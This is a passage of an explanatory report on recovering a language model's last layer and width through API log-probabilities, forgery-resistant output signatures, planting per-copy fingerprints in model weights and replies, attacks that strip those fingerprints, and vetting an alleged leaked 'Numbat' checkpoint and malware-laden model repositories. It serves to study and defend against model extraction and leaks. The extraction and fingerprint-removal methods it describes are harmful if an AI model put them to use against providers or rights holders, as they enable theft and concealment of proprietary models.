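| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
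| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

According to the paper's text, recovering the layer worked on all five models, but the results table marks that step as not carried out on the last three, to keep their weights secure. The researchers therefore demonstrated the recovery only on ada and babbage, two small models that OpenAI has since retired, and they deleted the data afterwards.

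Working separately, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They estimated that such a measurement costs under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Widths are traditionally powers of two, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted answers had inflated their estimate. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token.

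The measurement is more reliable than the guess. LLaMA's larger versions have widths of 5,120 and 6,656, which aren't powers of two, and a width of 4,608 (36 × 128) would fit the measured range without assuming that any answers were corrupted. The estimated parameter count is even less reliable, because the method doesn't reveal how many layers a model has. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, could also have many more parameters than its width suggests.

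### What they did not recover

Neither group recovered any layer except the last. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer has about 410 million weights, or 6 per cent of the total. The other 94 per cent turn the prompt into the hidden vector, and the model cannot run without them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer, because the earlier layers contain non-linear steps that destroy the simple mixtures.

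Even for the last layer, the method recovers only the true weight matrix multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. In the toy model, for example, if the first weight in every row is doubled and the earlier layers supply a/2 instead of a, the logits stay the same, so an outsider can't tell which weights are the real ones. After allowing for the unknown matrix, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. If the developer has quantised the weights, only one version of the matrix should consist entirely of permitted values, which could in principle remove the ambiguity. But finding that version is one of a class of problems with no known efficient general solution.

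Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. A competitor could use the width to estimate a model's size and running cost, but would gain far more from distilling the model into a student model that can answer questions.

### How the owner can recognise its model

In the toy model, the logits for "mat" and "lap" add up to the same total as those for "floor" and "roof", whatever the prompt. Both totals are a + 2b. The equation also holds for log-probabilities, because subtracting the same number from all four scores lowers both totals equally. It would almost certainly not hold for a model with different weights. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are normally 95,903 independent equations like this, and together they identify the last layer.

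The owner knows its model's last layer, so it can check, without knowing the prompt, whether a list of probabilities could have come from its model. The check still works if a service puts secret instructions in front of every request, because they change the probabilities but not the space of outputs that the last layer allows. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of a small Pythia model and found that an output from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. They also suggested using the method to catch companies that sell access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use.

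A match is strong evidence that the service uses the same last layer, but a mismatch doesn't rule out a copied model, since light fine-tuning is enough to move the space. If the probabilities change from one week to the next but the space doesn't, the operator has probably changed its hidden instructions or fine-tuned only the earlier layers.

The check also needs far more log-probabilities than most services return. An investigator who receives 20 has 20 equations in 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 entries of the hidden vector and the number that the softmax subtracts), so nearly any model of that width would fit. The operator of a stolen model has no reason to return thousands of log-probabilities, or to offer a logit bias that would let an investigator reconstruct them.

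### A signature that is hard to forge

Someone who has measured a model's space can invent outputs that lie in it. For example, the logits 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1 satisfy the toy model's equation even if no prompt produces them. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used a stricter condition to rule out such made-up outputs.

Nearly all modern models normalise the hidden vector (scale it to a fixed length) just before the last layer. If that length is 1 in the toy model, then a² + b² = 1, which holds for all three prompts in the table. The logit for "mat" is 2a and the logit for "roof" is b, so (mat/2)² + roof² = 1, the equation of an ellipse. The invented logits give 1 + 1 = 2, so they are not on the ellipse. Real models also apply a learned stretch and shift, but their outputs still lie on an ellipse, in thousands of dimensions instead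 of two.

To check whether a model produced an output, a verifier reverses the model's last layer and checks whether the resulting vector has the right length. The verifier needs one full list of log-probabilities and the parameters of the last layer and the normalisation, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, reversing the layer takes about 410 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do easily. In a test with four open models, the model that had produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the finished OLMo 2 model from a slightly earlier checkpoint.

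A forger without those parameters has to collect h(h + 3)/2 outputs to determine the ellipse of a model of width h, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

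The forger then has to solve for the ellipse. The time needed grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. However, they extrapolated from timings on ellipses of at most 256 dimensions and advised readers to treat the figure as a rough guide, and nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

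The researchers propose that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a customer complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse. A dishonest customer could still splice together genuine lists of log-probabilities from different answers to make a false sentence. To catch this, the third party would need a record of everything the provider sent, or a program that tests whether each list fits the text before it.

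The signature is less useful for tracing a leak. A thief who has the weights also has the ellipse, so the stolen copy's outputs carry the same signature as the original's. A valid signature therefore identifies the model but not whoever is running it. The thief can also remove the signature by fine-tuning the last layer.

### What APIs return in 2026

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to them. Most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model chose and no longer accept a logit bias, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

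In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23 per cent of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These included all the available xAI models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. The documented maximum for OpenAI's current interface is 20, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026).

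Whether OpenAI's newer models return log-probabilities depends on whether reasoning is switched on. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* notes that reasoning models have not returned them since the first, o1-preview. GPT-5.1 and several later models do return them with reasoning switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested the API found that GPT-5.1 gave up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for two or more. GPT-5.4 later returned 20. The errors look more like a fault than a policy, because OpenAI's API has a separate message for refusing such requests.

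Whether Google provides log-probabilities depends on the product. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, can return them for the chosen token and its top alternatives. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini API does not provide them, so the researchers used Vertex AI instead.

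### Estimating size from one probability per token

Ellis and colleagues tested how much an outsider can still learn about a model when its API returns only one log-probability per token and doesn't allow logit bias. Their method, NightVision, uses prompts that make the model's next token very unpredictable. They repeat these prompts many times so that the answers to different prompts share enough tokens to fill a table of scores. They estimate the model's width from this table, using much the same analysis as in 2024. They estimate the number of layers from how quickly response time grows as prompts get longer, using open models of known size for comparison.

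On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 per cent on average, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. An error of that size would put an 8-billion-parameter model at about 4 or 12 billion.

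NightVision is also expensive. It needed between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method, typically about 400 billion per model. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, that would cost $1.2 million. The researchers measured response times on servers they set up themselves, and a busy commercial service would probably be harder to time. NightVision shows that tighter APIs still reveal something, but few competitors would pay over a million dollars for such a rough estimate.

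An API that withheld every probability would still reveal something about its model's size through the text it returns. Ellis and colleagues describe another 2026 method, by Bojie Li, that estimates size from how many obscure factual questions the model answers correctly. The method works because a larger model can memorise more facts.

### Useful probabilities or a closed model

Customers can use probabilities to pick out doubtful classifications for a person to review, or to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning from the log-probabilities of one token. They calculated that checking a GPT-4.1 service every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the model's text output.

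An API that returns probabilities can expose more than the model's last layer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains that a full list of probabilities contains all the information in the final hidden vector, and researchers have used such lists to reconstruct hidden prompts. Short lists reveal less, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were often enough to predict, with better-than-chance accuracy, details of the input that nobody had asked the model about. Probabilities also make distillation more efficient. For a provider with confidential instructions or many customers who distill its model, these risks are better reasons for caution than the loss of one layer.

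Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences. A provider can replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which stops the attack but still lets customers block words. It can also refuse requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding noise to the logits would also hide the last layer, but could make the model less useful. The researchers also added dummy dimensions to the smallest GPT-2 to make its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

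Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should leave this access open, because customers gain more from being able to audit a model than the provider loses. They are probably right about the last layer, which is of little use to a competitor. But a customer can monitor a model or judge its confidence with a few log-probabilities and no logit bias, so most providers can offer those benefits without exposing the layer. Signatures are the exception, because a provider that wanted outsiders to verify them would have to return thousands of log-probabilities per token, and anyone who collected enough of those could also calculate the model's width.

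## Marking each copy before it leaves the developer

Every copy of a model has the same output signature, so the developer can't use it to tell which customer leaked a copy. To find out, the developer has to make each copy slightly different before sending it out, by planting a fingerprint, or mark. This is a secret behaviour or pattern that the developer can later look for.

### Whose model and whose copy

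Suppose a developer trains its model to answer a secret question with "hedgehog" and sends the same file to 50 customers. If an anonymous model later gives that answer, the developer knows that it comes from its own model, but not which customer received that copy. If each customer's copy has its own secret question, the anonymous model will give the secret answer to only one of the 50 questions, which identifies the customer. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which proposes a tracing scheme for jointly trained models, treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving modification as three separate capabilities. A mark may prove ownership without identifying the recipient or surviving modification.

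A separate mark on each copy identifies the copy that leaked, but not the person who leaked it. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked miqu model carried a watermark, but he did not describe it.

Ten features that can each take two forms are enough to number 1,024 recipients (2¹⁰). Each of ten secret questions, for instance, could have one answer that stands for 0 and another for 1. Recipient 613 would get the copy whose answers spell 1001100101, which is 613 in binary. But if all 1,024 numbers are in use, misreading the last answer would wrongly identify recipient 612. The developer can reduce this risk by using five questions for each digit and taking the majority answer. If fine-tuning has a 10 per cent chance of spoiling each answer, independently of the others, this raises the chance of reading the whole number correctly from 35 to 92 per cent.

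### Preparing the copies

The kind of mark a developer needs depends on where a leaked copy turns up. An investigator who finds the file can read a mark directly from the weights. If the copy is running behind somebody else's service, the mark has to show in its replies. The developer can't know which will happen, so it is safest to plant both kinds.

The developer then makes a separate file for each recipient, including its own staff and any cloud company that will host the model, and records who received which file and when. Updates need marks too. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several participants train together, notes that a dishonest participant may choose to leak an earlier version with a weaker mark.

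Before sending anything, the developer needs dated proof of what it planted. It can list the recipients, secret questions and expected answers in a file, add a long random number, and compute the file's cryptographic hash, a checksum from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file. The developer deposits the hash with a notary or a public timestamping service and keeps the file secret. If it later reveals the file, anyone can check that it matches the deposited hash.

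Next, the developer compares each marked copy with the unmarked model on a range of tests, because an average score can hide damage to one ability. When Microsoft researchers marked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with one type of question, its score for following instructions rose by 17 per cent, but its score on school mathematics problems fell by 6.2 per cent.

Finally, the developer should rehearse a leak. One employee takes a marked copy, quantises it, fine-tunes it and puts it behind an ordinary API. A colleague who doesn't know which copy was used then tries to identify it. The colleague should also test several unmarked models, because a procedure that matches those to a recipient would lead the developer to accuse innocent people.

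### Secret questions and answers

Most marks for language models use the design introduced in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). The researchers composed ten secret prompts from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and trained models to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training also included 50 ordinary instructions and answers so that the models would otherwise behave normally. Marking a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one processor.

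They marked eleven models in this way and then fine-tuned them on ordinary datasets of 15,000 to 73,000 examples. The most durable version kept all ten pairs on every model, but to check it the developer needs part of the suspect model's weights and a small extra component that it kept secret. A simpler version, which needs only the suspect model's replies, kept between 32 and 78 per cent of the pairs. Placing the secret inside a natural-sounding conversation raised this to 100 per cent in eleven of twelve tests on four models, and to 75 per cent in the other.

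Ordinary prompts never produced the hedgehog answer in those twelve tests, but in one test 35.7 per cent of prompts that resembled the secret ones did. A recipient could therefore find the mark by accident, without knowing an exact secret prompt.

Scalable Fingerprinting, a method from 2025, replaces the gibberish with ordinary questions that have slightly odd answers. In an example from *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), the marked model answers "What is the official language of Germany?" with "Deutsch". The method's developers put 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without making it less useful, and found that the pairs persisted after standard fine-tuning. That many pairs is enough to give each of 1,000 recipients 20 unique ones, though each copy would need its own training run.

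The operator of a stolen model can also give it standing instructions that change how it answers. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, found that Scalable Fingerprinting's success rate fell from 100 per cent to below 10 per cent when they gave a marked Llama 3 stylistic instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. One of Scalable Fingerprinting's settings brought the rate back to about 90 per cent, but the model then followed ordinary instructions less reliably.

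The Chain & Hash method trains the model on secret questions under many different standing instructions. It also prevents the developer from choosing the answers freely. The developer writes ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the developer computes a hash of that question combined with the full lists of questions and replies. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the reply. Changing one question changes all ten hashes.

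Russinovich and colleagues marked four models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the models gave the expected replies with a probability of 94 to 100 per cent. They then fine-tuned two of the models and calculated how many questions they would need to ask for a 99 per cent chance of getting two different correct answers. In 46 of 48 combinations of model, question type and standing instruction, 25 or fewer were enough, but the worst combination needed 270. Marking a model took between eight minutes and ten hours on eight powerful processors, so a developer with hundreds of recipients would need significant computing time.

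### Marks written into the weights

A developer can also mark a copy by rearranging the model's weights in a way that doesn't change anything it writes. If the next layer adds together the results of two units, swapping those units along with their connections leaves the sum unchanged. Seven units can be arranged in 5,040 orders, enough to give each of 1,024 recipients a different one, and a layer of a large language model has thousands of units. A method by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues uses changes of this kind, which leave the output the same. Russinovich and colleagues class the method as a fingerprint.

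This kind of mark needs no training and can't reduce quality, because every copy computes the same function. The order should survive quantisation, which rounds the weights but leaves them in place, but a mark hidden in the last few bits of each weight would disappear when someone converted the file to 4 bits. An investigator needs the file to read either mark. A recipient who suspects that the order encodes a message can rearrange the weights without harming the model, so the method is best suited to catching people who don't know that their copy is unique.

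### Marks read from probabilities

Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, planted no questions or answers. They fine-tuned each model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news summaries, and later tested whether a suspect had memorised them. A model usually gives a memorised text a higher probability than close variants of it. To measure the difference, an investigator makes variants by replacing 30 per cent of the tokens and calculates

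D = log p(text) − average of log p(variant).

Common phrases can also score highly, so the investigator subtracts the value of D for a reference model trained on different texts of the same kind. Suppose the suspect model gives a text a log-probability of −80 and its variants an average of −110, while the reference model gives −95 and −112. D is 30 for the suspect model and 17 for the reference model, and the difference of 13 suggests that the suspect model was trained on the text.

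Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5 per cent of unfamiliar texts would pass. On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 97 to 100 per cent of the planted texts passed. After further fine-tuning, 15 to 98 per cent passed, depending on the model and the texts. Even 15 per cent would be unlikely with an unmarked model, where about five texts in 100 would pass. If the texts are independent, the chance of 15 or more passing is about 1 in 7,000.

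EverTracer requires the probability of every token in a text that the investigator supplies. Few commercial APIs provide that, so the method is better suited to model files than to hosted services.

### Marks made of invented facts

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 300 short narratives about six members of two invented families and trained three models on them. To check a suspect model, an investigator gives it the first half of a narrative and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half. The investigator does the same with control texts that were not part of the mark. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen narrative scores higher than a randomly chosen control text, so a model that has not learned about the families should get about 50 per cent.

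All three marked models scored 100 per cent before fine-tuning and between 62 and 100 per cent after it. A score of 62 is weak evidence, because an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55. Xu and colleagues compare their scores directly with the share of question-and-answer pairs that survive in other methods. The two measures are not equivalent, because a model that has forgotten the families still scores about 50 per cent, whereas a model that has forgotten every question-and-answer pair scores 0.

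The mark did not reduce average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and Llama 2's average rose from 55.9 to 58.8 per cent. To trace individual recipients, a developer would have to invent different families for each one and check that the model doesn't confuse the families. The KinGuard experiments did not test this.

### How well the marks survive

| Design | Models tested | What the developer plants | After fine-tuning | After merging | Unmarked models or ordinary text |
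|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, conversational version | Four, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 10 pairs | 75–100% of pairs in the original tests; 0–100% in EverTracer's | Mixed results | No secret answers to ordinary prompts |
| Chain & Hash | Four, up to 13 billion | 10 pairs | Two correct answers within 1–270 questions; 0% of pairs in EverTracer's tests | Poor | Below 1 in 1,000 per pair |
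| EverTracer | Four, 7 or 8 billion | 100 texts | 15–98% of texts | Still detectable when the marked model contributed a tenth | At most 5% of texts |
| KinGuard | Three, 7 or 8 billion | Over 300 narratives | Score of 62–100% | Score near 100% | Score of 55% |

Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, and hobbyists do it routinely. In the EverTracer tests, which merged marked and unmarked versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, Instructional Fingerprinting held up better than Chain & Hash. In the KinGuard tests on Llama 2, merging quickly erased both marks.

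The results for Chain & Hash after fine-tuning seem to contradict each other. This may be partly because Russinovich and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get two correct answers, while the EverTracer tests measured the share of pairs that still worked. A model that gives the secret answer once in twenty attempts could pass the first test and fail the second. The EverTracer researchers may also have trained the mark less thoroughly. In each study, the researchers' own method performed best, which is another reason for a developer to test the mark on its own model.

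Quantisation matters because people who leak or share models often shrink them first, as happened with miqu. When Russinovich and colleagues quantised their marked models to 8 bits, the probability of the secret answers usually fell by less than 0.5 per cent and never by as much as 2.5 per cent. The KinGuard experiments and the main EverTracer experiments do not cover quantisation. None of these results shows that a mark survives at 4 bits, so the rehearsal should include a 4-bit copy.

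### The chance of an accidental match

Suppose each recipient's copy has 20 secret pairs, and an unrelated model matches any given pair with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the pairs are independent, the probability of at least eight matches is the sum, for k from 8 to 20, of

C(20, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. The first term dominates, and the total is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

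A lower threshold would catch more damaged copies but produce more accidental matches. Chain & Hash accepts two matches out of ten, which gives a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000 under the same assumptions. That is low enough for testing one suspect, but a developer who screened 100,000 unrelated models from a public site could expect four or five to match.

The risk of a false match also grows with the number of recipients, because the developer tests the suspect model against every recipient's list. With 20 pairs per list and a threshold of two, an unrelated model has a 0.019 per cent chance of matching any given list. Against 1,024 lists, the expected number of false matches is 0.19, so roughly one unrelated model in six would match at least one list. If the developer screened 10,000 unrelated models, it would get about 1,900 false matches. Raising the threshold to five pairs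 would reduce that expected total to less than 0.001.

These calculations fail if the pairs aren't independent. In Instructional Fingerprinting, all ten prompts have the same answer, so a faulty model that keeps repeating that word would match all ten. A model that agrees with everything might match several of Chain & Hash's replies. If one unrelated model in 100,000 behaves this way, the actual false-positive rate is at least 1 in 100,000, however many pairs the developer adds. The figure of 10⁻¹⁹ assumes independent pairs, and nobody should present it to a court as the probability that a suspect is innocent.

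A developer can get a more realistic limit on the rate of false matches by testing models that don't carry the mark. If it tests 1,000 of them and none matches, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The test should include models that also tend to answer oddly and, above all, unmarked relatives of the developer's own model, because a descendant of a published base model may share many habits with a private model built on the same base.

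### Recipients who compare copies

Two recipients can compare or combine their copies to alter the mark. Suppose four recipients have the numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. The recipients with 01 and 10 see that their copies differ in both places. They can take one digit from each copy to produce 00 or 11, which incriminates a recipient who had no part in the leak.

Codes designed for this problem give every recipient a much longer number, chosen so that any mixture of copies remains statistically closer to the copies it came from than to anyone else's. The required length grows with the square of the number of conspirators, so a code that withstands ten must be about 25 times as long as one that withstands two. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions that existing marks may not hold enough bits for such codes. It instead proposes marks that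 make an image generator unusable if someone combines two copies, which could prevent a leak as well as trace it. In experiments on jointly trained models, *BlackCATT* found that simply putting a different mark in each copy did not reliably expose recipients who pooled their copies.

Russinovich and colleagues suggest giving every pair of recipients at least two secret questions that only their copies share. If someone combines two copies and keeps only the answers on which both agree, the combined model still answers that pair's questions, which identify both recipients. With two questions per pair, N recipients need N(N − 1) questions in total, so 20 recipients would need 380, with 38 in each copy.

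Two shared questions per pair are too few for a thousand recipients. A group of 1,024 recipients contains 523,776 possible pairs. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each question, it has a one-in-a-million chance of matching both of a given pair's questions. The developer could therefore expect about one false accusation for every two innocent models it tested. Three recipients who pool their copies may also have no question that all three share, unless the developer has planned for groups of that size.

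### False claims and spent secrets

A mark also has to convince people who don't trust the developer. Anyone could find a strange question that a competitor's model already answers oddly and claim to have planted the answer. Chain & Hash makes this harder because the hash determines the answers. The probability of guessing all ten answers is at most 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴.

However, its verification rule requires only two correct answers out of ten, which offers much less protection. Suppose a dishonest claimant writes questions to which the competitor's model naturally gives one of the 256 replies. Each list of ten questions would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of passing, and the claimant could keep changing the list until one passed. A judge should therefore require more matches, or a hash deposited before the competitor's model existed.

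A thief can also add their own mark to a stolen model. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling the resulting ownership dispute by examining the earliest public version. If that version carries only the developer's mark and the disputed model carries both, the developer's mark came first. A private model has no public version, so its developer must rely on the deposited hash and a securely stored original.

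Every demonstration uses up some of the evidence. The operator of a suspect service may record a secret question when the developer sends it, and block it later. With Chain & Hash, the developer has to reveal all ten questions to prove that the hash produced the answers, so one public demonstration uses up the whole list. A developer should plant several independent lists, use one for a first private test and keep the others for an independent expert or a court.

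### Operators who try to defeat the mark

Most durability tests use changes that an innocent customer might make. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, instead tested ten designs against an operator who wants to hide the model's origin. This operator has the marked weights and knows how the design works, but does not know the secret questions. The researchers measured the share of those questions that no longer revealed the mark, and used four benchmarks to check that the model was still useful.

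Eight of the ten designs plant a mark, and the other two rely on peculiarities the model already has. The attacks succeeded on 100 per cent of the secret questions for six of the eight designs that plant a mark, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and the method behind Scalable Fingerprinting. They succeeded on 94 per cent for EditMF, which plants its mark by editing facts stored in the model. The attacks also completely defeated both designs that don't plant a mark.

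DSWatermark had the best result, with the attack succeeding on 65 per cent of its questions. It puts a statistical pattern into replies on chosen subjects instead of fixing particular answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* describes a design of this kind and reports no abnormal rate of false positives.

An attack that succeeds on 94 per cent of questions can still leave useful evidence if there are enough questions, though one that succeeds on all of them leaves none. If six out of 100 secret pairs still work, and each would match by chance once in 1,000 times, the probability of that many matches occurring by chance is about one in a billion, again assuming independence.

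Nasery and colleagues tested neither EverTracer nor KinGuard. They left out EverTracer because they studied only methods that use a model's text replies, and KinGuard appeared after their study. So neither method has passed the kind of test that the older designs failed. The researchers also assumed that the investigator could reach the model only through the operator's service, where the operator can interfere with its inputs and outputs. An investigator who obtains the model file can run it without that interference, though the operator may already have altered the weights.

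## Examining a file said to be a leaked or copied model

An investigator who has a model's files can look for its origin even if nobody planted a mark in them, because ordinary training leaves intrinsic fingerprints, features of the weights that survive many later changes. Before comparing these with another model's, the investigator has to find out whether the files contain a working model. The easiest steps should come first, which are making the files safe to open, checking whether their sizes and settings agree, and testing whether the weights were ever trained. Running the model and comparing it with those it may derive from is worthwhile only after these steps.

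The alleged Numbat checkpoint shows how much the early checks can establish. By November 1, 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user called burner22 claimed in *numbat* to be publishing an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. It supposedly had about 14 trillion parameters, five times as many as Kimi K3.

### Opening the files safely

Hive Security warns that a model file in the older pickle format can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, and that the trust_remote_code setting lets a repository's own programs run. The safetensors format avoids the first danger because it holds only numbers and a plain description of them. Numbat's weights are in safetensors, but burner22 also supplies Python programs for loading them, and both recommended loading methods run those programs.

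Attackers can use a famous name to get people to download malware. The Hacker News (2026) described a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that installed data-stealing software. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though whoever ran it may have inflated the count.

A repository can also become dangerous after an investigator has checked it. According to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a security researcher scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five supposedly uncensored models. In two of them, which appeared in mid-November 2026, the uploader first hid the malware after the end of the model data, where nothing ran it. On November 26 the uploader changed the chat template, a small program in the file that formats messages for the model, and the new template started the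 malware.

The investigator should record the exact version and a cryptographic hash of every file, copy them to a computer with no network connection or stored passwords, and read the uploader's code before running any of it.

### Do the sizes add up?

A safetensors file lists its blocks of weights and their number formats in a header at the start. An investigator can fetch the headers alone and check the layout of a 7.72-terabyte model without downloading the weights.

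According to burner22, Numbat's 772 files total 7,720,300,817,720 bytes. That is 4.4 bits for each of the claimed 14 trillion weights. The claimed format, Nvidia's NVFP4, stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, the files could hold 13.7 trillion weights, which rounds to the claimed 14 trillion.

Hugging Face displays the model's size as 6.8 trillion parameters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, because software usually packs two 4-bit weights into one 8-bit entry, and half of 13.7 trillion is about 6.9 trillion. But the scaling factors would add 0.9 trillion entries, so the figures roughly match only if the display leaves those out. An investigator could check this in the headers.

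The claimed layout is also plausible. Numbat supposedly has 114 layers, each with 1,225 experts (small sub-networks, only a few of which the model uses for any one token). If the experts hold nearly all the weights, each expert has about 98 million, which is a reasonable size.

None of this is evidence that the model is real. A short program could fill 772 files with random numbers in the right format, and the sums would still work out. The uploader also points out that the scaling factors and 4-bit values decode consistently, but any quantisation program produces consistent values from any numbers. The training log and test scores in the repository are text files that anyone could have written.

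The name is no better as evidence. burner22 says that a comment in Claude Code's source code, which leaked in March, mentions the launch of "numbat", so a hoaxer had seven months to pick up the name. The uploader says Anthropic's staff put the model in Nvidia's format to test it on about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which have no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic. That would be a strange choice of format, but the story is possible because the chips could expand the weights before using them.

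OpenAI's gpt-oss is an example of leaked details that proved correct. A few days before its release in August 2025, a configuration file circulated online. It described a model with 36 layers, 128 experts per layer and a width of 2,880. If each expert has three square matrices of that width, the experts contain

36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880² ≈ 114.7 billion weights.

On August 5, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which has this layout and about 117 billion parameters, including those outside the experts. Outsiders could confirm that the configuration was authentic because OpenAI published the model. The configuration alone would not have been enough to prove this, and neither is Numbat's.

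### Did anyone train the weights?

A weight matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in each direction. If a matrix has m rows and n columns of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n). For 4,096 rows, 1,024 columns and a standard deviation of 0.02, the limits are 0.64 and 1.92.

Training strengthens some directions far more than others. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that many trained networks have a long tail of singular values beyond the random limit. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained much smaller networks to sort inputs into classes. In all 240 networks that learned the task, the first layer had one fewer significant dimension than there were classes, so a network with ten classes had nine. Large language models have no such simple rule, but their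 matrices should still look different from noise.

An investigator can check a suspect matrix for signs of training without knowing how a forger generated the numbers. The investigator randomly shuffles the matrix's entries, which destroys any structure but keeps the same numbers, and compares the singular values before and after. If they hardly change, the matrix shows no sign of training. A single matrix could be an exception, so the investigator should repeat the test across several layers.

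Another quick test is to compare rows of the embedding table, which lists the numbers that represent each token. In a trained model, related words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar rows. In a table of random numbers with 8,000 columns, the cosine similarity of two rows (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular) is usually within 0.02 of zero. If Numbat's first file contains the embedding table, as first files often do, a 10-gigabyte download would be enough to run this test.

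### Do parts of Numbat match generated random numbers?

Another claim is that parts of Numbat match the output of a random number generator. The same seed and software always produce the same numbers, as with the noise in NovelAI's image generator. If somebody reproduced an entire attention matrix from a seed, that matrix could not have come from training, and the file would almost certainly be a fake.

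A match in only some rows would be much weaker evidence, because genuine models keep a few of their random starting values. For example, training may never change the row for a token that doesn't occur in the training text. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes how the researcher Will DePue used these values to work out which chips had generated a model's starting weights. The generator divides its work among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on the chip. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, whereas with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

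DePue reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit on an Nvidia B300 chip. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 chip reproduced all 57,344 surviving values he had identified, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). Both models are trained and work well, so an investigator who found the same rows in an unknown file would be wrong to call it untrained.

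Such a search also needs a strict threshold, because some combinations will fit fairly well by luck. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout, and estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations from chance. The best matches for his six main models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations from chance, and changing the seed by one destroyed the match.

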